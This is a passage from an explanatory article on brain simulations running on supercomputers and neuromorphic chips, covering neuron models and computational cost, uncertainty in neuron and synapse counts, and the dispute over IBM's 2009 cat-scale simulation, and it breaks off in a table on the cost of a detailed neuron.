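# Brain simulations on supercomputers and neuromorphic chips, and what they show about the computing power of a brain

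## What a brain simulation computes and what a brain-equivalence claim asserts

A brain simulation computes the electrical activity of a network of model nerve cells over time. Most run as programs on supercomputers, but some run on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits run networks of spiking neurons directly and keep memory next to the processing. Since 2006, research groups and companies have announced simulations or chips on the scale of a mouse, rat, cat, monkey or human brain, or some percentage of one.

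Such an announcement usually includes a brain-equivalence claim, meaning a claim that a machine or simulation matches a brain, or a stated fraction of one, in some respect. People can easily turn that claim into an estimate of how much computing power a brain needs. To judge the claim or the estimate, a reader needs to know something about what these programs calculate and how well the sizes of the compared brains are known.

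### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals from other neurons and sends out its own. Incoming signals raise or lower its membrane potential, the voltage between its inside and outside. When this voltage rises past a critical level, the neuron emits a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along an output fibre to other cells. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so modellers ignore their shape and keep only their timing.

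A synapse is the connection through which a spike in one neuron affects another. Synapses differ in strength, delay, and whether they make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Their strength also changes with activity. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and presume it is the basis of learning. In a simulation, a synapse is only a record of a target neuron, a strength and a delay.

### One model neuron, step by step

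The commonest model in large simulations is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook, take as the starting point for more elaborate ones. It is a point neuron, meaning that it has no shape: one equation adds up all the inputs, wherever on the cell they arrive. (A multi-compartment neuron, by contrast, has branches cut into many electrically coupled pieces, each with its own equations.) The textbook's section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives the equation by treating the cell membrane as a capacitor that leaks:

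τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u is the membrane potential, u_rest its resting value, I(t) the input current and R the membrane resistance. The time constant τ, typically around 10 milliseconds, sets how fast the charge leaks away. Spikes come from a separate rule: when u reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets u to a lower value.

The equation takes little computation to solve. Without input, the voltage's distance from rest shrinks by a fixed proportion in each time step. With a step of 1 millisecond and a τ of 10 milliseconds, about 90.5% of it remains. A very short input pulse makes the voltage jump. So in each step the program multiplies the distance from rest by 0.905, adds the jumps from any spikes that have arrived, and compares the result with the threshold. In an illustrative case, the threshold lies 15 millivolts above rest, each arriving spike adds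 0.5 millivolts, and the neuron returns to rest after firing.

| Step (1 ms) | Left from the previous step (mV) | Spikes arriving | Potential above rest (mV) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 | no spike |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | no spike |
| 3 | 4.9 | 12 | 10.9 | no spike |
| 4 | 9.9 | 12 | 15.9 | spike, then reset to 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | no spike |

If the same three volleys had arrived 10 milliseconds apart, most of the effect of each would have leaked away before the next arrived. The potential would have peaked at about 9 millivolts, and the neuron would not have fired. Even this simple model, which needs only a few arithmetic operations per step, is therefore sensitive to timing.

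### The simulation loop

A network simulation repeats that calculation for every neuron and carries the resulting spikes to their targets. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle that most large simulation programs follow. First, each processor updates its own neurons. It can do this briefly without data from the other processors, because no spike takes effect sooner than the shortest delay in the network. Then the processors exchange the spikes their neurons have just fired. Finally, each processor delivers the incoming spikes. For each spike, it looks up every synapse the spike must pass through, reads the synapse's strength and delay, and adds the strength to a slot in the target neuron's buffer. The strength stays there until it is due.

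*Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation methods, breaks the cost of one simulated second into two parts, which one can write as

cost = c_U · N/dt + c_P · F · N · p

N is the number of neurons, dt is the time step, F is the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and p is the number of targets each neuron has. c_U is the amount of computation needed to update one neuron once, and c_P is the amount needed to deliver one spike at one synapse. The first term grows with the number of neurons and the second with the number of synapses.

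A widely used model of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, covers the tissue under one square millimetre of surface, with on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten seconds of activity in this model include about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion deliveries at synapses. With the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, simulating those ten seconds also takes roughly 10 billion neuron updates. Deliveries and updates are nearly equal in number, so whichever takes longer to perform once accounts for more of the running time.

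The review took neuron updates to be typically much more demanding than spike delivery, but warned that this depends on the program. For simple neurons on large machines, Pronold and colleagues report that delivery is the main bottleneck, ahead of both the updates and communication between machines. A delivery involves almost no arithmetic, but the synapse and its target can be anywhere in memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. As a network grows from a hundred thousand neurons towards a billion, the synapses handled by one processor thread come from more and more different senders, until hardly any two have the same sender and each delivery needs its own search. Pronold and colleagues halved the number of instructions in this phase and cut simulation time by up to 40%. According to their analysis, further progress requires shorter waits for memory. A processor's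 rated arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how much arithmetic it performs when running a brain simulation.

Synapses also take up most of the memory. In the program that Pronold and colleagues studied, a neuron needs more than a kilobyte and a synapse only a few tens of bytes, but a cortical neuron may have ten thousand synapses. Some programs don't store synapses. As Senk and colleagues point out, a program can regenerate the connections of the square-millimetre model from a random-number formula as needed, and can give all synapses from one population of neurons the same strength, without changing the statistics researchers use to check the model. A simulation with "a billion synapses" may therefore store a billion separate records or only a rule for generating them. A rule is enough only while the strengths stay fixed, because plasticity gives each synapse its own history, which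 the program has to store.

### Biological time and the slowdown factor

A simulation's biological time is the length of brain activity it covers. The slowdown factor is the time the computer takes divided by the biological time. A simulation with a factor of 1 runs in real time, and one with a factor of 2,400 takes 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. Senk and colleagues call this ratio the "real-time factor", as does *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026).

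Both studies time only the part of the run in which the network is active. Senk and colleagues exclude building the network and a warm-up period, and the 2026 measurements generally also exclude copying spikes to the host computer. This is reasonable for comparing machines, but the factor understates how long a user would wait.

Senk and colleagues collected published runs of the square-millimetre model from 2018 to 2023. The slowdown factors range from 20 down to 0.05, a 400-fold spread for the same network. Speed therefore depends on the machine and the program, and doesn't measure how large or lifelike the network is. It does limit what researchers can study. Spikes take milliseconds, but Wang and Aimone (2024) note in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that learning takes seconds or longer and many neurological conditions develop over weeks and months. For that reason, they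 would like simulations to run much faster than real time. At a slowdown factor of 10, simulating a day of learning takes ten days.

### How many neurons and synapses a brain has

A claim about size compares the simulation with a biological count, and the counts are less settled than the announcements suggest.

| | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | about 10–20 million | about 0.2–2 × 10^11 |
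| Cat cortex | about 250–750 million | about 0.5–7.5 × 10^12 |
| Macaque cortex | about 1–3 billion | about 0.2–3 × 10^13 |
| Human cortex | about 7–32 billion | about 0.6–3.6 × 10^14 |
| Whole human brain | about 61–99 billion | about 1–10 × 10^14 |

The synapse figures for the three animals are rough estimates, made by multiplying each neuron count by 2,160 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* cites the lower value, which was measured in one region of the macaque cortex. The upper value is a common round number, and the mouse neuron count is also a round number. For the cat, *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* gives 250 million cortical neurons, about a third of the figure IBM used for its 2009 cat-scale run. The macaque range, which also covers the baboon, comes from *The elephant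 brain in numbers*.

Almost everyone quotes 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the number to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains, using the same technique, gives 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely overlap, and none of sex, age or brain weight clearly explains the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure, although Lent's own group produced the lower counts. The standard value for the cortex alone is 16 billion, but *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion and individual counts from about 7 to 32 billion.

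Synapses are harder to count. Two studies that estimated them from tissue samples agree well. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) found 1.64 × 10^14 in five young men, and *Aging and the human neocortex* found about 1.5 × 10^14. Other totals come from multiplication, so any error in the multiplier carries over to the total. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists 3.6 × 10^14, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but notes that this multiplier does not appear in the work cited for it. Density estimates also differ. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, while a comparison of 25 primate species found about 256 million in the two regions it examined, a difference that changes the total by a factor of 2.6.

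Nobody seems to have a good count of the synapses outside the neocortex. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* extrapolates from the neocortex, which makes up about 80% of the brain's volume and consumes about 44% of its energy. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapses are proportional to volume, and about 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use. With 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, that gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain. Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*, a September 2026 magazine introduction, gives "some 100 trillion", or 10^14. Wang and Aimone call 10^15 a conservative estimate, which they reach by assuming 100 billion neurons with up to 10,000 connections each.

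That product looks too high to be called "conservative", because most of the brain's neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with only a handful of synapses each. AI Impacts found a similar error in another popular figure, 7 × 10^14, which applies an average synapse count for neocortical neurons to every neuron in the brain. The evidence favours a total in the low hundreds of trillions, but 10^15 is still used.

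The percentage of a human brain that a simulation covers depends heavily on the count used for the brain. A simulation with 10^13 synapses has 10% of a human brain's synapses if the brain has 10^14, and 1% if it has 10^15. For neurons, the percentage depends on whether the comparison is with the cortex or the whole brain. A simulation with 1.6 billion neurons has 10% as many as a 16-billion-neuron cortex, but less than 2% as many as an 86-billion-neuron brain. The two counts are easy to mix up. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain, and All of the Cat Brain* gives "the brain" 20 billion neurons, which is a figure for the cortex.

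### From a run to a brain

The reasoning that leads from a simulation to a statement about brains usually goes unstated. Written out, it has four steps:

1. A run on a certain machine had N neurons and S synapses.
2. A certain brain has about N neurons and S synapses.
3. So the machine matches that brain.
4. So the brain needs about that machine's computing power.

Discover's headline, *IBM's billion neuron simulation can match a cat's brainpower*, went from a neuron count to a claim of matching brainpower. The Scientific American piece reported IBM's forecast that rivalling the human cortex would take 880,000 processors.

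Counting can settle the first two steps, within the ranges above. The third also assumes that two networks with equal numbers of neurons and synapses are equal in whatever respect the speaker means. The fourth makes several more assumptions. It treats the machine's capacity, usually in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), as work the simulation performed, but much of that capacity may have sat idle while the machine waited for memory. It ignores the slowdown factor, although a simulation running 100 times slower than real time would need about 100 times the effective speed to keep up with a brain. It also assumes that the model includes everything the brain uses and that no method could do the same job with less computation. Some of these errors overstate what a brain requires and others understate it, so the machine's rating is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

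Much of the confusion comes from the word "matches", which can refer to several properties of a simulation, including its size, detail, speed and wiring. A simulation is brain-scale if it has about as many neurons and synapses as a given brain or cortex, whether or not it behaves like one. Detail is how much of the biology of each neuron and synapse the equations retain. Wang and Aimone expect added detail to greatly increase the computing resources needed for a simulation of the same size, and think that simulating learning and branching neurons could eventually take more resources for neurons than for synapses. Speed is measured by the slowdown factor. Wiring is whether the connections follow those of a real brain or come from a random-number generator with roughly the right averages. Gawrylewski notes that the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain has 139,000 neurons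 and 50 million connections. No such map exists for a human brain, so no simulation can copy a human brain synapse by synapse.

The last is function, meaning whether the network's activity, or the behaviour it drives, resembles the animal's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests. Researchers can compare the model's predictions with recordings of neural activity not used to fit it, or they can connect the model to a real or simulated body and compare its movements with the original animal's. The report calls a model a "simulation" only if it matches its target's outputs, and an "emulation" only if it does so through the same internal causes. By that standard, a randomly wired network with as many neurons as a cat's brain is not yet a simulation of one. Because the looser usage is too well established to avoid, "simulation" here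 means any run of a network of model neurons.

A simulation can match a brain in one of these respects without matching it in the others. The square-millimetre model became hundreds of times faster with no change in its size or equations. Realistic activity also does not confirm that a model's neurons and synapses are accurate. The model reproduces the irregular, unsynchronised firing of real cortex at plausible rates, but Senk and colleagues note that a mean-field theory also predicts the main statistics of that activity. Such a theory tracks the average behaviour of whole populations and contains no individual neurons or synapses.

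## IBM's cat-scale simulation and the counting of neurons and synapses

Between December 2006 and November 2009, a group led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California ran four increasingly large simulations. The group labelled them by their numbers of neurons and synapses, as 40% of a mouse cortex, a rat cortex, 1% of a human cortex and a cat cortex. The cat-scale simulation won a well-known supercomputing prize and led to headlines about a computer as smart as a cat. It also drew an angry open letter from Henry Markram, who led a rival simulation project.

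### Four simulations, sized by memory

Modha (2009) lists the whole series in *Archives for 2009*. The rat and cat figures in the table come from the group's two conference papers and differ slightly from those in his list.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Memory per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse cortex, December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 20 bytes |
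| Rat cortex, April 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | 18 bytes |
| 1% of a human cortex, March 2009 | 200 million | 1.97 trillion | 32,768 | 32 TB | 16 bytes |
| Cat cortex, November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 16 bytes |

The last column, the machine's memory divided by the number of synapses, hardly changes even though the number of synapses grows almost 180-fold. IBM's program stored a separate record for every synapse, so the memory of the largest computer the group could get determined how many synapses the network had, and therefore the choice of animal. When TechNewsWorld asked why the simulation had passed the scale of a cat's brain but fallen short of a human's, Modha answered that the available supercomputers allowed nothing bigger.

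The percentages depend on whether one counts neurons or synapses. Modha (2007), in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*, puts one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex at 8 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each. The first simulation had 8 million neurons but only 6,300 synapses per neuron, so it had half the neurons in a whole mouse cortex and about 40% of the synapses. IBM used the 40% figure.

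### How the C2 program works

IBM called its program C2. In *FAQs and Summary*, Modha (2007) describes a version of the usual cycle of updating neurons and delivering spikes, with a one-millisecond time step in the rat-scale run.

C2 adds a learning rule to this cycle, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The program therefore visits a synapse both when its sending neuron fires and when its receiving neuron fires.

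Modha calculated that one second of activity in a rat-scale network, with each neuron firing once a second, requires 55 billion neuron updates, nearly 900 billion synapse updates and the delivery of about 450 billion spikes. To run in real time on the 2007 machine, the program could use no more than 16 bytes of memory and 175 floating-point operations per second for each synapse, and no more than 66 bytes for each spike message. C2 reduced communication by bundling messages. The network fitted into memory, but it ran about nine times slower than real time.

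All four simulations used point neurons, whose equations imitate how a neuron responds to input without modelling the chemistry behind the response. By the cat-scale run, these neurons included firing-rate adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to fire less often when its input stays constant. The synapses imitated four types of channel found in the cortex, each with its own time course and dependence on the receiving neuron's voltage. These models were more detailed than the simplest ones, which use one equation per neuron and fixed synapses.

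### Two runs on one machine

The group ran its cat-scale work on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was installing in the spring of 2009. Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, quotes a Livermore director who welcomed the runs because they tested the new machine by using every node and all of its memory.

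*The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports two cat simulations, though most accounts describe only one. The first had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, with connections based on measurements of real tissue. The second had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, with random connections.

IBM announced "1 billion" neurons and "10 trillion" synapses. These figures match neither run exactly but look like roundings of those for the second, randomly connected network. IBM's statement that the simulation reached 4.5% of the human cortex also fits that network, which has exactly 4.5% of the 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses given in Scientific American. The network with measured connections has 8% of the neurons and 4.4% of the synapses. The announcement therefore seems to have taken its sizes from the randomly connected network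 and its description of lifelike wiring from the network with measured connections.

Even the measured connections came from a statistical map of the circuits in cat cortex rather than from the wiring of a particular cat. The map gives the average number of connections between one type of neuron and another, and a program can use these averages to generate any number of individual connections at random. The model covered sections of cortex and also the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain through which most signals from the senses reach the cortex. The simulation on Dawn was closer to a very large sheet of typical cortex than to the cortex of a cat. In 2009 Modha's group was still working on dividing the simulated cortex into areas, such as those for vision and movement, and on adding the long-range fibres that connect them.

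Both networks also had more synapses than the roughly six trillion IBM estimated for a cat's cortex, and the larger one had more than six times as many neurons, going by the more recent count of 250 million for the cat. The larger network's 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses both fall within the ranges for a macaque. By these figures, Modha's group had already run a simulation at the scale of a monkey's cortex, which he described as a goal for the future.

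### Three figures for its speed

The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) reported that the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, but also that it ran 83 times slower. Both figures came from Modha's announcement, which did not explain why they differed.

The figure of 83 is the slowdown per hertz, meaning for each spike per second that the average neuron fires. The rat-scale paper used the same measure and reported 9 seconds of computer time per hertz. If running time grows in proportion to the firing rate, a slowdown of 83 per hertz becomes 100 at an average of 1.2 spikes per second and 1,000 at 12. Both rates are plausible for cortex, so the wider range may cover networks with different levels of activity.

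The proportion can only be approximate, because the cat-scale runs updated every neuron at each 0.1-millisecond time step, whether or not it fired. That makes 10,000 updates per neuron for each second of simulated activity, or 16 trillion for all 1.6 billion neurons, while each hertz of firing adds about 9 trillion spike deliveries. A quieter network would therefore run slower than the per-hertz figure predicts.

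The finer time step also partly explains why the cat-scale run was about nine times slower per hertz than the rat-scale one, even though it used more than four times as many processors. Each processor took ten times as many steps per simulated second and handled about 60 million synapses, compared with 13 million in 2007.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Cat Brain Inspires Computer Design* later described the computer as 83 times slower than a real cat. It left out the words "per hertz" and presented the most favourable of the three figures as the speed of the whole simulation.

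### What the simulated cortex did

In some runs, the IBM group gave the model a stimulus and watched the activity spread. It started in the thalamus and reached the fourth and sixth of the cortex's six layers, then the second, third and fifth, while also spreading sideways within each layer. The delays before different populations of neurons responded matched those measured in mammals. In other runs, the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a real cortex does during sleep or quiet waking. It also produced rhythms at 8 to 12 hertz and above 30 hertz, two frequency bands seen in brain recordings.

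Modha called the spread of activity "remarkably similar" to what experimenters see in real brains. A model with badly chosen settings would not show this, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the simulation worked like a cat's cortex. The order in which the layers respond depends heavily on which layers are connected, and the modellers had taken those connections from cat tissue. Modha's announcement also did not identify any kind of activity that appeared only once the network had reached the size of a cat's cortex.

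The group did not show that the network had learned anything, although every synapse could change. In a film that IBM released with the announcement, activity spreads outwards from a stimulus shaped like the company's logo. Modha warned that the film showed how information spreads and that the simulator was "NOT learning the IBM logo". Learning experiments would have been slow, because the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. One minute of simulated experience would have taken between 1.7 and 17 hours on one of the largest computers in the world.

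Modha also wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat". Neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a system that thinks, and he hoped the model would help researchers look for one. Two years earlier, he had answered "No" to the question of whether the rat-scale simulation was a rat brain, and had compared any such model to a cartoon.

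### What the Gordon Bell Prize rewards

On 19 November 2009, the day after IBM's announcement, the paper on the two runs won the ACM Gordon Bell Prize. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives the prize every year for achievements in high-performance computing, to track how well the largest computers perform on real scientific problems. The paper won in a special category, which the judges can use for innovative techniques, good performance for the price, or unusual types of computation. According to Vu, it won for new techniques that brought a real application to new levels of performance.

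The paper had a good case by those criteria. Its two simulations filled almost all of Dawn's memory and kept more than 147,000 processors working on a single problem. Brain simulations are difficult for such machines because any neuron may have to send a spike to almost any processor.

The citation for a best-paper award within IBM, which Modha (2010) reproduced, calls the work the first cat-scale simulation of a cortex. It also praises the group for measuring both weak and strong scaling. Weak scaling tests whether the running time stays constant when the network and the machine grow together. Strong scaling tests how much faster a network of fixed size runs on more processors.

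These are judgements about software and size. A jury can make them without considering whether the network does anything a cat does, and the Gordon Bell Prize does not require it to. News readers had little reason to know this. Scientific American reported in 2010 that Modha had won the prize for a program that "simulated a cat brain", which makes it sound as if the jury had assessed the biology.

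### From "cat-scale" to "as smart as a cat"

The press release from IBM (2009) made this kind of reading easy. Its first sentence announces progress toward a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition. A reader who missed the word "toward" would have thought IBM had already built such a computer. The simulation had shown none of these abilities. They were the aims of a long-term project that DARPA, the US military research agency, was funding to develop a brain-like chip.

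The release also described the "first near real-time cortical simulation of the brain" to exceed the scale of a cat cortex. Modha's group had used "near real-time" in 2007 for a simulation that ran about ten times slower than a brain, but this one ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a brain. The phrase "of the brain" suggests a whole brain, but the model contained only cortex and thalamus.

Journalists then removed the remaining qualifications. VentureBeat (2009) called the simulation "near-instantaneous" and said the computer's intelligence approached "the smarts of a cat". IEET's *IBM Moves Closer to Creating Computer Based on Insights from the Brain*, a commentary published by a technology think tank, referred to a "real-time computer-simulated cat brain". TechRadar ran two stories, *IBM's latest supercomputer is cleverer than a cat* and *IBM creates computer that thinks like a cat*. The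 second said the computer monitored the world a bit like a cat does, though the network had no senses and received only the patterns that the researchers fed into it. Beciri (2009) used the headline *147000 CPUs are "as smart as a cat"* for text taken almost directly from IBM's release.

On the same day, IBM announced BlueMatter, a program that estimates the paths of long-range nerve fibres in the human brain from magnetic resonance scans. Discover mistakenly credited BlueMatter with the cat simulation, which ran on C2.

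Some coverage was more careful. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) used "brain" instead of "cortex" in its headline, but said that the system could not reproduce an animal's behaviour. After Markram's letter, IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) tried to explain the assumptions behind the dispute in plain language, for readers wondering whether the simulation was a fraud. But two years later, Scientific American still reported that IBM had managed to "completely simulate" the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat.

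The press exaggerated, but IBM deserves much of the blame. Its press release opened with references to cognition and a cat. Modha's disclaimers were clear and public, but they appeared far down a long Q&A page on his own website.

### What equal counts establish

By matching the counts, the Dawn runs showed that a computer with 144 terabytes of memory can hold about nine trillion synapses, each with its own changing strength, and can simulate a second of their activity in minutes. That works out to about 16 bytes per synapse, a figure engineers can use for this type of model. IBM extrapolated from the runs to project a human-scale simulation on an exaflop machine in 2019.

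The neuron and synapse counts alone are less impressive than they sound, because a simulation can reach them with very little hardware if it runs slowly enough. acamedia.info's *Large brain simulations* describes a model associated with the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that ran at the size of a human brain, with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, on only 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate, a slowdown factor of more than four million. The model had no plasticity, but it had over a hundred times as many synapses as IBM's cat-scale simulation. IBM's achievement was therefore to combine size, which is all that "cat-scale" describes, with individually stored, changeable synapses and enough speed to make experiments possible.

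Networks with the same number of neurons and synapses can differ in whether they stay active. In 2007 the IBM group varied the maximum strength of the synapses in its large cortical models, some with 8,000 synapses per neuron and others with 16,000. Activity died out, stayed stable or grew into an avalanche depending on that strength and on how much stimulation the network received, even when the number of synapses per neuron was the same. When stimulation was weak, a stable range was harder to find in the networks with more synapses per neuron, so adding synapses to match an animal's count can make lifelike activity harder to obtain.

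## The Blue Brain objection and the question of biological detail

On 23 November 2009, five days after IBM's announcement, Henry Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, calling the cat-scale simulation a scam and a hoax. Markram was a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland. His main scientific complaint was that IBM's model neurons left out nearly everything a real neuron contains. If the missing parts matter, a network can have as many neurons as a cat's cortex and still reveal little about the computing power a cat's brain needs.

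Markram had a stake in the dispute because he led Blue Brain, a project that simulates small pieces of rat cortex in much greater detail. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, IBM and EPFL began Blue Brain together in 2005 to show off IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Relations soured when Modha started a competing project inside IBM. Markram sent copies of his letter to many reporters. But he knew the subject well, having done pioneering experiments on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the learning rule in IBM's program.

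### Testing the letter's claims

The full text, which jbenet (2012) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, has six numbered points and begins with the neurons. Markram wrote that IBM's point neurons were "missing 99.999% of the brain", with no branches, no detailed ion channels and the simplest equation imaginable. The percentage is impossible to check because he did not say what he was counting. He was right about the branches, as Scientific American also described IBM's neurons as having only a cell body and simplified spikes. But the equation was not the simplest available, since it included firing-rate adaptation and four types of synaptic channel. Seung put Modha's neurons between Blue Brain's and a still simpler model in which a neuron just adds up weighted votes.

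Markram also called such simulations trivial and decades old. He wrote that his group had run tens of millions of point neurons as a benchmark four years earlier, and that anyone with a big enough computer could run a billion. IBM's numbers partly support him, since the machine's memory determined the size of each network. But he also claimed that NEST and several other existing programs could run the same simulation immediately.

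Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, disagreed, telling IEEE Spectrum that he didn't think other programs could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. He was also impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% between processors. Chandler had little reason to flatter IBM, because his university was a subcontractor to two of its competitors in the same DARPA programme. Markram offered no test at that size, and his benchmark networks were many times smaller. NEST did run a network of similar size in 2013, on a newer machine, so IBM's program was not the only one that could work at that scale. But Markram probably overstated how easily others could have matched it in 2009.

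His best-known line was that IBM's simulation was "not even close to an ants brain in complexity". An ant has well under a million neurons, and IBM's network had thousands of times as many. If complexity means what the animal can do, an ant far exceeds both IBM's simulation and Blue Brain, neither of which walked or looked for food. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that nobody in 2009 had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

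The remaining charge was deception. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* (2009) reported Markram's claim that no qualified neuroscientist would consider the simulation close to a cat's brain. According to IEEE Spectrum, Modha corrected every journalist who interviewed him, insisting that it was "a cat-SCALE simulation" and not a cat brain. This is a better defense of Modha than of IBM's press release. The two men also used "scale" differently: Modha meant the number of neurons and synapses, while Markram would not call a network cat-scale unless its neurons resembled a cat's.

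Lastly, Markram accused Modha of borrowing the phrase "reverse engineering", and the sequence from mouse to human, from Blue Brain. Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, did describe Blue Brain as an attempt to reverse-engineer a mammal's brain. But Mind Hacks' *Media cat and mouse game with brain simulations* recalled that headlines some months earlier had also exaggerated Blue Brain's work, crediting it with simulating a mouse brain when it aimed only to simulate cortical columns, small units of cortical tissue.

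Other researchers thought the argument about realism had no single answer. Richard Granger of Dartmouth told IEEE Spectrum that the field needed large and small models at low, middle and high levels of detail, and he named Markram's work as a prominent example. Jim Olds of George Mason University said that neuroscience lacked a theory identifying the brain's basic unit. Olds said Markram had bet on the neuron, but the unit might be the ion channel or the synaptic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron's branch where a synapse sits. The two projects also had different aims. Markram wanted to study diseases such as Alzheimer's, while Modha's group was working towards a brain-like chip.

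### How a multi-compartment neuron works

A real neuron has branches called dendrites, which receive most of its inputs, and an axon, which carries its spikes away. The voltage can differ from one part of the cell to another. A multi-compartment model captures these differences by dividing the neuron's branches into pieces short enough to have roughly one voltage throughout.

Each piece, or compartment, has an equation like the one for the leaky point neuron, with extra terms for its neighbours and its ion channels:

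C · dV_i/dt = −g_leak · (V_i − E_leak) − I_channels + Σ g_ij · (V_j − V_i) + I_syn

V_i is the voltage of compartment i and C is its capacitance, its ability to store charge. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage towards a resting value E_leak. I_channels is the current through the ion channels and I_syn is the current from synapses on that compartment. The sum adds the current from each neighbouring compartment, which is proportional to the voltage difference and to g_ij, how easily current flows between the two.

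Suppose three compartments lie in a row, and an input raises the voltage of the outermost one by 10 millivolts. In each time step, 10% of the voltage difference between neighbours passes along the branch, and every compartment loses 1% of its voltage through the leak. After one step the voltages are 8.9, 1.0 and 0 millivolts above rest, and after two steps they are about 8.0, 1.7 and 0.1. The input reaches the far end late and much weaker. In a point neuron, the same input would have its full effect at once, wherever it arrived on the cell.

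If the compartments are made shorter and shorter, the equations for a stretch of branch with only a leak approach the cable equation, which engineers first used to describe signals in undersea telegraph cables:

τ · ∂V/∂t = λ² · ∂²V/∂x² − V

Here V is the voltage above rest, x is the distance along the branch and τ is the membrane time constant. The length constant λ is the distance over which a steady voltage in a long branch falls to 37% of its starting value, and brief signals fade over shorter distances. For a branch two micrometres thick with typical membrane properties, λ is about 0.8 millimetres.

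Ion channels are protein pores that let particular charged atoms through the membrane, and many open or close depending on the voltage. The standard description, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed in the early 1950s, gives the sodium current as

I_Na = g_Na · m³ · h · (V − E_Na)

g_Na is the conductance with every sodium channel open, and E_Na is the voltage at which the sodium current stops. The variables m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels have opened and how many remain available. Each follows its own equation, such as dm/dt = (m_∞(V) − m)/τ_m(V), in which m moves towards a value set by the voltage. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, and the incoming sodium raises the voltage further. The result is a spike, which then ends as h falls and potassium channels open. The program therefore does not need the point neuron's rule for emitting a spike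 and resetting the voltage.

In each time step, the program does the following:

1. It updates the opening variables of every channel type in every compartment, using the latest voltages.
2. It calculates the channel and synaptic currents.
3. It solves for all the cell's voltages together, because each depends on its neighbours. For a branching tree, the work grows in proportion to the number of compartments.
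4. It checks whether the cell has produced a spike and, if so, sends it to synapses on particular compartments of other cells.

The number of compartments per neuron varies widely between models. A cortical column model from the Jones CompNeuro Lab has seven or nine compartments for each pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, and one for each inhibitory neuron. Blue Brain's neurons have hundreds. *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a model of mouse motor cortex in which one type of cell has more than 700.

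### What one detailed neuron costs

The table gives a rough estimate of how much computation this detail adds, based on five arithmetic operations for each update of a point neuron and 50 for each update of a compartment. The 50 is a guess, since a compartment with only a leak needs fewer and one with many channel types needs more. The detailed models also take shorter time steps, here 0.025 milliseconds instead of 0.1, because the channels behind a spike change quickly.

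| Model neuron | Compartments | Steps per simulated second | Operations per simulated second | Cost relative to a point neuron |
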